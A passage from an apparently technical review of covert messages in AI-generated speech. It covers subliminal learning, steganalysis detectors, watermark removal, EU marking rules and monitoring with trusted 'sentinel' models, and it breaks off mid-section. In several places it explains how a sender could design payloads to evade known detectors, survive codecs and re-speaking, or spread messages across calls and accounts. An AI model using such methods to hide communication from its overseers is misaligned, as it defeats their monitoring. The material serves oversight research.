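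Fine-tuning might avoid some of these problems. A developer could divide a codec's tokens into two groups, much as Meier and colleagues divided a vocabulary, and train the model to favour one group to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. Speech uses far more tokens per second than text, so the model could repeat each bit many times. This is a reasonable extrapolation from the text results, but it needs to be tested on speech.

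### Signals that pass through training data

A model's output can also influence another model during training, without anyone choosing a message. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher that it loved owls, had it generate number sequences, and removed any outputs that referred to the trait. After training on the numbers, a student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

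Gisler and colleagues tested whether faithful paraphrases could have the same effect. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher that "loved" dolphins reworded sentences about unrelated subjects, and filters removed paraphrases that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal. Students trained on the rest chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than those trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was still 18.1 points when the sentences criticised dolphins. It was also strong for eagles, but weak for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls.

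These results raise a similar concern about synthetic speech. If a developer trained a new voice model on recordings from an older one, the recordings might carry a trait that didn't appear in their transcripts. Checking the transcripts would then miss the trait, even if they were perfectly accurate.

Subliminal learning can cross from text to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number sequences, then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. When the student's teacher loved cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 points more often than it did with the original model, but colours and art styles barely changed. Students of a teacher that hated cats also produced more cats, so the students had mainly acquired the topic rather than the preference.

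The image generator used the student's internal representations, which is how a change learned from numbers could reach the pictures. Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker also receives representations from its Thinker, so a trait learned from text could conceivably affect the voice. But the colour and style results show that a change in representations doesn't always alter the output.

Whether subliminal learning is a general property of language models is disputed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it comes from a particular low-cost way of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small addition,

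$$W = W_0 + sBA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices and $s$ sets the size of the change. The rank, which is the number of columns in $B$, limits how complicated the change can be.

They found that the effect usually rose with rank and then fell, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. One Qwen model originally named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named the wolf 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect also depended on context: at rank 32, removing the system prompt used in training reduced the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

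*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks, so the effect is harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of number sequences. But the study largely followed the original training settings, which used LoRA for open models, so it probably doesn't answer the objection. Amjith and colleagues also used LoRA. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method.

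Even if Nief and colleagues are right, the effect could still matter because many developers use LoRA. The effect's sensitivity to rank and context would make it an unreliable way to send a chosen message, but an unwanted trait could still spread by accident. None of these studies tested speech. Researchers could do so directly by training separate copies of a voice model on recordings of the same transcripts from two teachers with different traits, then checking whether the copies acquired different traits.

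## How well do detectors find hidden data in speech?

Detectors can find hidden data in speech very accurately when they have been trained on the same hiding method and similar audio. On other methods, their accuracy can fall to the level of guessing. If hidden messages are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Training and scoring a detector

Steganalysis is the search for hidden payloads. Researchers usually train a neural network on pairs of labeled recordings, each pair consisting of a clean recording (the cover) and a copy with random bits hidden in it (the stego version). The speaker, words and background noise are the same in both, so the network has to learn the traces that the hiding method leaves. The researchers then test it on recordings that weren't in the training set.

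The usual score is the detection error,

$$P_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{FA} + P_{MD}),$$

where $P_{FA}$ is the share of clean recordings that the detector flags and $P_{MD}$ is the share of payloads that it misses. An error of 50% is no better than chance. A detector that flags everything catches every payload but still scores 50%. Test sets usually contain equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, in which case accuracy is 100% minus the detection error.

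### Compressed telephone speech

In *Hierarchical Graph Neural Network for Compressed Speech Steganalysis*, Hemis, Kheddar and colleagues (2025) compressed 72 hours of English speech and 41 hours of Chinese speech with the telephone codec G.729A. They tested one hiding method, which conceals bits in the codec's choice of table entries. They varied the embedding rate, the share of available places that carry hidden bits, from 20% to 100%.

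Their detector treats each short frame of speech as a point in a graph, links frames that are close in time, and combines information along the links. This suits the hiding method, which barely changes the average of the codec's numbers but disturbs how the numbers in different frames relate. The table shows the percentage of clips that the detector classified correctly.

| Clip length | 20% embedding rate | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
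|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 70.20 | 83.35 | 92.58 | 95.63 | 98.26 |
| 5 seconds | 90.76 | 98.88 | 99.89 | 99.97 | 99.98 |
| 10 seconds | 95.17 | 99.68 | 99.94 | 100 | 100 |

Longer clips help most when the payload is small. With ten-second clips at the 20% rate, the detector wrongly flagged 72 of 1,583 clean clips (4.5%) and missed 80 of 1,583 payloads (5.1%). Checking each clip took about 0.045 seconds on an ordinary processor, so processing time is unlikely to stop anyone from screening calls this way.

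Small design choices greatly affected accuracy. When the researchers used only the last of the network's three pooling steps, which average information across frames, accuracy on the same ten-second clips fell from 95.17% to 52.56%. An overseer who had built only that version might have concluded that the hiding method was undetectable, so one detector's failure to find hidden data is weak evidence that audio is clean.

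The high scores may be somewhat inflated. The researchers divided the clips at random and don't mention keeping speakers or recordings separate, so the detector may have trained on other clips from the same recordings it was tested on. The detector also reads the codec's compressed data. Hemis and colleagues explain that this hiding method adds very little distortion to the decoded speech, so an overseer who had saved only the sound would find the hidden data harder to detect. They expect the detector to be much less effective on other codecs and hiding methods.

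### Other methods and new speakers

In *DASM*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on a mixture of four hiding methods and measured their accuracy on each method. DASM is the training procedure they developed, and CCN and SS-QCCN are older detectors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Detector and embedding rate | Codec table entries | Pitch values | Least significant bits | Compression codes |
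|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN, 50% | 90.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| SS-QCCN, 50% | 91.7 | 51.1 | 48.0 | 50.2 |
| DASM, 50% | 93.7 | 82.4 | 96.7 | 99.4 |
| DASM, 10% | 63.2 | 52.1 | 97.1 | 99.8 |

The older detectors detected one hiding method and performed at about chance on the other three, even though the training data included examples of all four. CCN scored only 50.4% here on data hidden in pitch values, which is odd because *Efficient Streaming Voice Steganalysis in Challenging Detection Scenarios* (2024) describes it as an efficient detector of such data. The way Zhou and colleagues adapted CCN may have contributed to the low score.

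DASM did much better overall, but at the 10% rate it was close to guessing on pitch values. Its accuracy on the last two methods didn't fall when the payload shrank to a fifth of its size. Less hidden data is normally harder to detect, so the detector may have picked up some other difference between the clean and altered files, such as how the researchers processed them. Zhou and colleagues also give two different averages for ordinary training at the 10% rate, 54.6% and 72.8%, so it is unclear how much their procedure improves on it. They leave detection of unknown methods to future work.

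In *Evaluating Multimodal Steganalysis for Split-Payload Audiovisual Steganography*, Paudel, Jha and Parakh (2026) ran a small test of detectors on three actors who weren't in the training set. They divided messages between the sound and pictures of short videos. Detectors that received only the sound or only the pictures had a 50% error rate, while a detector that received both was right 93.62% of the time.

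The apparent benefit did not come from combining sound and pictures. Replacing the sound with zeros left the accuracy at 93.50%, while removing the pictures reduced it to 50%. All 153 payloads that the combined detector missed came from one actor. Paudel and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned something about the actors' identities rather than the traces of hidden data.

The audio result also doesn't show that a better audio detector would fail. The pictures-only detector scored exactly 50% even though the combined detector got useful information from the same pictures, so the single-input detectors may have failed to train.

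Research on images gives some idea of how detectors might perform on new hiding methods. In one comparison in *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026), the XuNet detector was right 70.68% of the time on one method and 45% to 51% of the time on six others. It was trained on pictures of faces and tested on more varied pictures, which may have contributed to the errors.

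*Stego Battlefield* (2026), another study of images, points out that the sender has an advantage because they can reuse one hiding program on many kinds of image, while a defender usually has to search without knowing which program was used. Running several detectors together covers more methods, but each detector still needs representative examples to train on.

Adding more varied training data may not be enough. Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing multi-corpus training in SSL-based anti-spoofing models*, studied the related task of detecting fake speech. Training on several collections of recordings didn't consistently improve their detectors and sometimes made them worse. The researchers attribute this to biases specific to each collection. A detector for hidden data could have the same problem, since the traces it looks for are often much fainter than the differences between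 collections.

### Hiding designed to evade detectors

A sender who knows which detectors are in use can design the hidden signal to evade them. Yan and colleagues tested their FGAS hiding scheme this way, using one-second clips and three detectors. On two collections of speech, the detection error was between 46.4% and 49.9% at 0.1 hidden bits per sample, and between 35.6% and 45.9% at one bit per sample.

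For comparison, one of these detectors had an error of 41.8% on an older hiding scheme at the lower payload and 14.9% at the higher one. So a large payload isn't necessarily easy to find. The evasion wasn't perfect, though, and a detector with a 45% error on one second of speech can still be useful to an overseer who has many seconds to examine.

The researchers designed FGAS against at least two of the three detectors, and they give conflicting accounts of whether they also used the third. The results therefore provide less evidence about detectors the sender knows nothing about.

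### What normal AI speech looks like

All of these detectors need a good example of clean audio. For synthetic speech, that means audio typical of the particular model version, because each version differs in pace, pitch and fine detail. A detector trained on human recordings, or on last month's version of a voice, may mistake these differences for hidden data. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026) describes a related problem called cover-source mismatch, which occurs when test images were processed differently from the training images.

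Generated speech can also differ from a model's training data without anyone intending it. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared human recordings with speech generated from the same text by Tacotron 2 and HiFi-GAN, an older text-to-speech model and vocoder. They estimated speaking rate by transcribing each recording automatically, estimating the number of syllables and dividing by the recording's length. Across 777 pairs, the generated speech averaged 4.356 syllables a second, compared with 4.222 in the human recordings the model had learned from.

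The training objective may explain the drift. For the same penalty, the researchers could speed up an utterance about 16 times as much as they could slow it down, so the model's small errors may have tended towards faster speech. They describe the result as preliminary.

A difference of 3% is hard to notice by ear, but it matters to a statistical detector. Nishi and colleagues put the total variation distance between the two sets of speaking rates at 0.103, which means that about 10% of the probability would have to move to make the distributions match. The best possible detector using only the speaking rate would then have an error of

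$$P_E = \frac{1 - 0.103}{2} \approx 44.9\%.$$

That is about the same as one detector's 45.0% error on FGAS audio with one bit hidden in every sample. Some of the 0.103 is probably sampling noise, since 777 pairs is a fairly small sample. But an ordinary quirk of a speech model can be as easy to detect as a large, carefully hidden payload.

An overseer with access to the model can reduce this problem by generating clean speech with the same version, voice and settings. If the suspected method works through the sampler, the overseer can also generate examples with known messages. Detectors can still fail, as when those that Chen and colleagues trained on WaveNet speech were wrong about half the time on their generative scheme. If the code is learned in the weights, the overseer doesn't know what an example should sound like and may have nothing to label as stego audio.

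### A million calls and ten payloads

Suppose a company screens one million calls, of which ten contain hidden payloads. Its detector catches 95% of payloads and flags 1% of clean calls, for a detection error of only 3%. On average it will find 9.5 of the ten payloads and raise 10,000 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.95}{10 \times 0.95 + 999{,}990 \times 0.01} \approx 0.00095,$$

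or about one in 1,050. Someone investigating the alerts would have to work through more than a thousand clean calls for each payload.

Catching all ten payloads would hardly change this, because the false alarms come from the clean calls. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Published tests are usually much too small to establish a rate that low. If a detector raised no false alarms on 1,583 clean clips, the number in Hemis and colleagues' test, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.2%, or about 1,900 false alarms in a million calls.

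The company also has to decide how to turn results for short clips into a decision about a whole call. A five-minute call contains 30 ten-second clips. If the false-alarm rate is 4.5% per clip and errors are independent, flagging every call with at least one suspicious clip would flag about 75% of clean calls. Adding up the evidence from all 30 clips would work much better.

### Pooling calls from one sender

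The same approach works across calls. Suppose the million calls come from 10,000 senders who make 100 calls each, and one sender sent all ten payloads. A sender with no payloads averages one false alarm. The sender of the payloads averages about ten alerts, 9.5 from the payloads and 0.9 from the other 90 calls.

If the company investigates only senders with at least eight alerts, it has about a 99% chance of catching the one with the payloads. The chance that at least one of the 9,999 clean senders reaches eight alerts is about 8%. The company is using the same detector that produced 10,000 false alarms, but it is now looking for repeated alerts from one sender.

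Pooling alerts by sender works only if the hidden messages are concentrated among a few senders. If ten senders each hide one message, each will have about two alerts on average, but about 2,640 clean senders will also have two or more because of false alarms, which makes pooling almost useless.

Pooling results from many clips can make even a very weak detector useful. If a detector misclassifies 45% of clean one-second clips and 45% of altered ones, a majority vote over ten minutes of speech would be wrong less than 1% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that any hidden data runs through the whole recording.

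In *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*, Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit on AI-generated images. They targeted a scheme in which the starting noise has the same total energy whenever it carries a message, a weakness that PRoADS may share. They ran the generator backwards to estimate the noise and checked how much its energy varied.

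With only one image, the detector could barely tell whether it contained a message, and its detection error was 48.4%. The error fell to 45.0% with batches of ten images and 34.0% with batches of 100. The test assumed that the images were independent and that either all or none in a batch contained messages, which favours the detector.

The researchers then changed the scheme so that the energy varied as it does in ordinary images. The detection error stayed near 50% however many images they pooled, and the receiver could read the message as well as before.

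A sender can also plan for pooling. *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (2019) describes spreading one message over many images. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes the opposite strategy of packing it into as few images as possible. Spreading a message over many calls would make each payload harder to detect, but the overseer would have more payloads to pool. Using many accounts would help the sender more, because the overseer might not know that the calls belong together.

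These calculations assume that a detector's errors are independent, which is probably their weakest point for voice agents. An agent usually has the same voice in every call, so a detector that mistakes a quirk of that voice for hidden data may flag call after call. Pooling the results from those calls would then make the mistake look more certain. Paudel and colleagues' detector made the opposite mistake of missing hidden data, and all of its misses came from one person.

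An overseer could instead look for outliers among customers who use the same model version and voice. A payload planted in one customer's deployment might stand out, because the other customers' audio would share the voice's quirks but not the payload. This wouldn't work for a code in the model's weights, because every customer's calls could carry it.

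## Can re-encoding or re-speaking the audio remove hidden data?

Re-encoding audio removes many hidden payloads, but a sender can design one to survive. Transcribing the speech and reading it out in a new voice should remove everything that isn't in the words, including most of the expression. An overseer who does either to every call doesn't need to detect hidden data first, so there are no false alarms to investigate. Both methods apply whether the data comes from a code in the model's weights or a payload that someone planted on the server.

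Most of the evidence comes from watermarks, which are built to survive ordinary audio processing. A payload without that protection would probably do worse in the same tests. But a sender who knows how the overseer cleans the audio can design the payload to withstand it, as watermark designers do. Most of the tests also use only one decoder per watermark, and a better decoder might still recover some of the data when that one fails.

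### Ordinary compression

Formats such as MP3 and AAC discard detail that people are unlikely to hear. That should destroy a message hidden in the last digits of the samples, and MP3 compression defeated the four older schemes that Yan and colleagues tested. Compression barely affects watermarks designed to survive it. In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked 46 clips of speech and music and compressed them at six MP3 and AAC settings. WavMark's decoder still read every bit correctly, while AudioSeal's read 99.7% of the bits correctly and recovered the complete 16-bit message 97.8% of the time.

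PRoADS showed that much larger payloads, hidden in general sounds, can also survive compression. Compression also mostly preserves pauses, stress and pitch, because listeners would notice if they changed.

Narrowing the frequency range has less predictable effects, because they depend on which frequencies carry the hidden data. Converting audio to 8,000 samples a second, the usual rate for telephone calls, removes everything above 4,000 hertz. One version of AudioSeal puts most of its signal between about 4,000 and 6,000 hertz, and after this conversion its decoder got 50.5% of the bits right, about the same as guessing. Another version uses frequencies below about 2,000 hertz, and its decoder still got 99.9% right. A sender who expected the audio to pass through a phone line could hide data in those lower frequencies.

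### Speech enhancement

Speech enhancement software removes background noise, so it may also remove a hidden signal, which resembles faint noise. Zhong, Wang and colleagues tested six enhancers on six watermarks, using 200 recordings (*The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement*, 2026). They set each detector to flag about 1% of unmarked speech, then counted how many marked recordings it still caught after enhancement.

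Four of the enhancers did little to hide watermarks from the detectors. Demucs and DeepFilterNet3 estimate the clean signal directly from the noisy one, and the detectors still identified 98.0% and 99.7% of marked recordings on average. Both were trained to remove noise that looks quite different from a watermark. SGMSE and FlowSE generate a clean spectrogram, but they hardly change speech that is already clean, and the detectors identified 94.2% and 92.8%.

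The other two, GenSE and UniSE, predict tokens for the clean speech, and a codec turns those tokens into a new waveform. A mark survives only if the tokens encode it. GenSE and UniSE removed five of the six marks almost completely. The sixth, AlignMark, follows the harmonic structure of the voice, and its detector still found the mark in 28.0% of recordings after GenSE and 9.5% after UniSE.

Adding noise before the enhancement made it more effective. Noise at a tenth of the speech's energy, followed by UniSE, reduced AlignMark's detection rate to 6.5%. The noise also made SGMSE and FlowSE effective against the other five marks, because these models then had to rebuild the speech. Noise alone at this level removed most of the marks but lowered an automatic naturalness rating to 1.47 out of five. UniSE raised the rating to 4.05.

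Unlike that rating, ViSQOL measures how much the speech still sounds like the original. The UniSE output scored 3.54 on ViSQOL, while the vocoder BigVGAN scored 4.78 when it rebuilt the marked speech. Zhong and colleagues explain that enhancers like UniSE change the speaker's timbre to some extent. They didn't count word errors, which matter because software that regenerates speech could change a name or a digit. They also didn't test payloads hidden in pauses or stress. An enhancer that preserved the timing of speech would probably preserve a payload hidden in pauses.

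### Neural codecs

A faint change to the waveform may not alter which table entries a neural codec chooses. If it doesn't, the codec rebuilds the same sound with or without the hidden bit. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, encountered this problem when they tried to train a watermark that had to pass through the table lookup. Their decoder never got more than about 70% of the bits right.

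WavMark survives MP3 well but does badly with neural codecs. Liu, Li and Yin (2026) found in *VocBulwark* that WavMark's decoder got 99.98% of bits right after MP3 at 64 kilobits a second, but only between 50.0% and 52.3% after each of four neural codecs (HiFiCodec, TiCodec, FACodec and STCodec). After EnCodec, a widely used neural codec, it got 49% right at both 12 and 24 kilobits a second.

Some of the VocBulwark results are odd. WavMark did better when EnCodec compressed the audio more heavily, getting 81.7% of bits right at 3 kilobits a second, whereas Wu, Huang and Toda (2026), in *NeuMark*, found it no better than chance even at that rate. AudioSeal got only 55.3% of bits right after 64-kilobit MP3 compression, although Kazempourradi and colleagues found it almost unaffected. Liu and colleagues used one-second clips, which may partly explain these results. But the studies agree that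 WavMark fails at EnCodec's higher rates, so that finding is fairly reliable.

Different ways of rebuilding the audio remove different marks. Zhong and colleagues compared EnCodec with BigVGAN, which reduces speech to a spectrogram and generates a new waveform from it. They counted a mark as removed if its detector still caught 10% or less of the marked recordings. The table shows the percentage that each detector caught.

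| Watermark | After EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second | After BigVGAN |
|---|---|---|
| WavMark | Removed | Removed |
| SilentCipher | Removed | Removed |
| AudioSeal | 100.0 | Removed |
| Timbre | Removed | 100.0 |
| Perth | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| AlignMark | 97.5 | 91.0 |

Using both would probably remove AudioSeal and Timbre, but Perth and AlignMark survived each treatment separately. The study didn't test the two in sequence.

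### Marks that survive the codec

A designer can also put the mark where the codec will preserve it. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) describes one such method, DeltaMark. It converts speech into EnCodec's internal representation, adds a small change that depends only on the message, and converts the result back into sound. The test used 2,000 three-second clips, each carrying 16 bits. The table gives the percentage of clips in which the decoder detected the mark, and the percentage in which it also got the full message right.

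| EnCodec treatment | DeltaMark detected | DeltaMark full message | AudioSeal detected | AudioSeal full message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, 24 kilobits a second | 99.9 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Two passes, 24 kilobits a second | 98.5 | 60.6 | 88.4 | 20.4 |
| Four passes, 24 kilobits a second | 89.3 | 24.6 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| One pass, 6 kilobits a second | 92.5 | 37.0 | 60.5 | 0.1 |
| One pass, 3 kilobits a second | 54.6 | 4.1 | 41.5 | 0.0 |

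WavMark's decoder detected nothing under any of these conditions. One pass at 3 kilobits per second damaged DeltaMark more than four passes at 24 kilobits per second.

A sender could get around a low rate of full-message recovery by repeating the message. If each clip had an independent 24.6% chance of delivering all 16 bits intact, sending the same bits in ten clips, or half a minute of speech, would deliver at least one intact copy about 94% of the time. The receiver would need some way to recognise the correct copy, such as a checksum. To send a yes-or-no answer, the sender could also mark the audio for yes and leave it unmarked for no, so the receiver would only need to detect the mark.

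Brulec and colleagues also trained a version of DeltaMark without any codec processing. After four passes, its decoder still detected 87.0% of marks, though it recovered only 4.4% of full messages. To find out why, the researchers measured how much of a change to the representation remained, in its original direction, after the audio went through EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second. About 46% of DeltaMark's change remained, compared with 24% of a random change of the same size, because the method had found changes that the codec encodes as part of the speech.

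NeuMark spreads 16 bits over the eight streams of table entries in another codec, SpeechTokenizer. The better of its two versions kept 98% of its bits after re-encoding with EnCodec at 6 kilobits a second, and nearly all of them after re-encoding with DAC, a codec that Wu and colleagues hadn't used in training.

*MARC* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) puts the mark in the sampler's choice of tokens, much as an operator or intruder could with a compromised speech model. Re-encoding often swaps one token for another, so the researchers found which swaps were common and sorted the tokens into 20 groups, aiming to keep commonly swapped tokens together. At each step, the sampler favours tokens from the group that matches the message, so a swap within that group leaves the message unchanged. The full-length version spreads 12 bits over 384 token choices, with a lot of repetition. In spoken dialogue, the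 decoder correctly recovered 95% to 99% of the bits after each of nine kinds of compression or resynthesis.

MARC's average accuracy of 97.8% after codec processing probably overstates how well a covert receiver would do. Its decoder lines up the tokens using the message it expects to find, and it can also use information about how the audio was processed. A covert receiver wouldn't know the message in advance or have that information. When Xu and colleagues removed the alignment search and the handling of repeated copies, accuracy fell to 74.6%. That is still well above chance, so a patient sender could probably get a short message through.

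VocBulwark builds marks into the vocoder and carries 100 bits a second. In a version based on the DiffWave vocoder, 91.7% to 99.0% of the bits were still correct after the same four codecs that reduced WavMark to near chance. If errors are random, even 91.7% accuracy allows about 59 bits a second, enough to send a four-digit code in a quarter of a second.

These marks use far less capacity than schemes in which a message replaces the sampler's random numbers. Re-encoding with an unfamiliar codec would probably break many of those schemes, because they need the audio to arrive almost unchanged. A sender who expects re-encoding has to use most of that capacity for repetition and error correction.

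Some codecs defeated particular marks. TiCodec reduced DeltaMark's detection rate to 6.9%, but VocBulwark's marks survived a version of the same codec. WavTokenizer, which compresses speech into a single stream of table entries, reduced the share of bits read correctly to 54% for NeuMark and to between 50% and 55% for the other five marks in that study. It looks like the most promising of these codecs as a defence, although neither the MARC nor the VocBulwark tests included it. An overseer could also choose a codec at random for each call so that a sender couldn't prepare for just one, but Xu and colleagues had already designed MARC to survive several codecs.

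### Transcription and a fresh voice

The most thorough way to remove hidden data is to transcribe the speech and have a second voice read the transcript. The second voice receives only text, so it can't reproduce the original pauses, pitch or waveform detail. None of the removal studies tested this method, but the reasoning behind it is fairly strong if two conditions hold.

First, the overseer has to control the second voice, including its sampler, because otherwise someone could hide data there. Second, the transcript should contain only words. Speech recognisers often add punctuation, and if a long pause in the original becomes a comma, the new voice may turn the comma back into a pause. The overseer could prevent this by deleting the punctuation and having a separate program add new punctuation based only on the words.

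Re-encoding or re-speaking the audio preserves the words, so any code in them, such as one based on word lengths, still gets through. Rewording the transcript would disrupt such codes, though faithful paraphrases still passed on a trait in the subliminal learning experiments.

Re-speaking the audio removes much of its expression. Laughter, sarcasm and hesitation disappear, and "I didn't say she stole the money" may come out with the stress on the wrong word. Recognition errors also become more serious, because the second voice reads a wrong digit as clearly as a right one. The caller has to wait for both programs to run, and may notice the delay in conversation.

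An overseer could restore some of the expression by sending emotion labels along with the words, but the labels could also carry hidden data. Suppose the original model can choose one of ten emotions for every 12-word sentence. At 150 words a minute, that is 12.5 labels a minute, or up to 0.69 bits a second. At that rate, sending a four-digit code would take 19 seconds, which is faster than with short and long pauses. With only two emotions, it would take 64 seconds. A separate model could instead choose the emotion from the transcript, so that the labels add no information beyond the words, but this would lose sarcasm that exists only in the voice.

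A milder treatment would set every pause to a standard length and keep the original voice. This would remove information hidden in pause lengths, but not in stress or pitch.

### Erasing the marks that identify synthetic speech

Cleaning software can't distinguish a hidden message from a provider's watermark. If it leaves DeltaMark intact, a message hidden with the same method can survive too. Removing all such hidden data would also remove the marks that identify speech as synthetic. Zhong and colleagues present their method as an attack on watermarks, and a fraudster could use it to make a cloned voice harder to trace.

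European law makes this a practical problem. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but, as Kazempourradi and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't name a technique or set a threshold. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

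The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is a voluntary guide to meeting this duty. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code generally asks signatories to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and an inaudible watermark, because no single technique is enough for compliance. A March 2026 draft also expected providers to preserve provenance information after generation, according to HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026). An overseer who stripped a watermark without replacing it would work against that aim.

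Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the Commission's final guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, exempt machine-to-machine outputs, short outputs, and intermediate outputs in closed production workflows from marking, but still require it for final outputs. Audio that passes from a speech model to a cleaning program might therefore not need a mark, while the speech that reaches the caller normally would. It is unclear whether regulators would treat a live voice agent as a closed production workflow.

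Whether the audio must be marked may also depend on how it is treated. The May 2026 draft of the guidelines counted noise reduction as standard editing, which is exempt, according to the law firm Covington. But the exemption is from a duty to add a new mark, so it doesn't necessarily allow an editor to erase an existing one. The final text changed some of the draft's examples, including the one on AI translation. Reading a transcript in a new synthetic voice is much harder to describe as editing, so the provider of that voice will probably have to mark the new audio.

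The simplest way to clean the audio and still meet this duty is to mark it again afterwards. The signed metadata also has to be added then, because re-encoding strips or invalidates the earlier record. If every call gets the same watermark identifier, its bits can't carry a message. A different identifier for each call would make recordings easier to trace, but 16 freely chosen bits could hold a four-digit code. The overseer would therefore have to assign the identifiers and check them.

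Adding a new mark doesn't remove an old one. When Xu and colleagues added a second MARC mark to audio that already had one, the original owner's decoder still decoded 88% of the bits correctly, down from 98%. That is useful for provenance, but it means the overseer still needs a separate cleaning step.

Cleaning can also make it harder to trace a recording to the model that first produced it. Logging both the original and cleaned versions would keep the recording traceable. The code of practice treats fingerprinting or logging as optional, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

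### What each treatment removes

In the table, "untested" means none of the removal studies measured that combination. Any expected result that follows it is an inference from how the treatment works.

| Channel | MP3 or AAC | Ordinary enhancement | Token-based enhancement | Neural codec | Transcription and fresh voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | Untested; should survive | Untested; should survive | Untested; should mostly survive | Untested; should mostly survive | Untested; should survive apart from recognition errors |
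| Pauses, stress and pitch | Untested; should survive | Untested; should survive | Untested; timing may survive | Untested; should mostly survive | Untested; should be lost |
| Waveform payloads not built to last | Lost in four older schemes | Untested | Untested; should be lost | Untested; should be lost | Untested; should be lost |
| Waveform watermarks | WavMark and AudioSeal survive | Mostly survive | Almost all lost | WavMark lost; AudioSeal weakens with each EnCodec pass | Untested; should be lost |
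| Marks in codec representations | DeltaMark survives | Untested | Untested | Survive EnCodec and DAC; DeltaMark lost in TiCodec, NeuMark in WavTokenizer | Untested; should be lost |
| Marks made by the sampler or vocoder | MARC and VocBulwark survive | Untested | Untested | Mostly survive | Untested; should be lost |
| Cost to expression | Little | Little | Changes in timbre and fine detail | Some loss of sound quality | Most of the original delivery |

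## Can hidden content be inferred from how the listener behaves?

A hidden message usually serves a purpose, such as helping its receiver make a decision, so an overseer can test for that benefit instead of searching for the message. The overseer gives the same signal to the suspected receiver and to a trusted listener that doesn't know any code, then compares how much the signal improves each one's decisions. This has worked in controlled tests on text models, but nobody appears to have tried it on speech. In principle it could catch even messages that provably can't be detected from the signal's statistics, because it doesn't depend on those statistics.

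### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define the usable information in a signal as the amount by which it improves a listener's performance on a task. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X$ the background information and $Z$ the signal. If $U$ is the best score the listener can achieve, the usable information is

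$$I(Z \to Y) = U(Y \mid X, Z) - U(Y \mid X).$$

The score can be anything the overseer cares about, such as the share of correct decisions. A message in French may contain a lot of information, but none of it is usable for a listener who understands only English.

The steganographic gap compares the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any hidden code:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{sentinel}}.$$

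Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap,

$$\tilde\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{receiver}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sentinel}}}{I_{\text{receiver}}}.$$

This is the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel can't get. It is 1 if the signal is useless to the sentinel and 0 if both benefit equally. It means little if the receiver gains nothing.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to keep track of a series of coin flips while writing its reasoning in codewords, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that knew none of the codewords and 0.29 with one that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon". In a simpler version that used just those two words, the sentinel worked out the code more often when the researchers made it reason for longer, and the gap shrank. The gap therefore depends on the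 sentinel, and a good enough sentinel can close it by breaking the code.

### The loan experiment

The researchers' most detailed test used invented loan applications. The lender accepted every English applicant and rejected every Welsh one, so income and expenses alone predicted the decision only about 70% of the time. A model wrote a summary of each application without mentioning nationality, and in a separate run it predicted the decision from the summary. The researchers trained the model to signal nationality in six ways.

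The receiver predicted the decision correctly 100% of the time with all six. The sentinel learned the same task from 1,500 ordinary summaries and was right 68.2% of the time on new ones. The table shows its accuracy on the encoded summaries. The gap here is the difference between the two models' accuracies. Defining the gap this way assumes that both models would do equally well without a summary.

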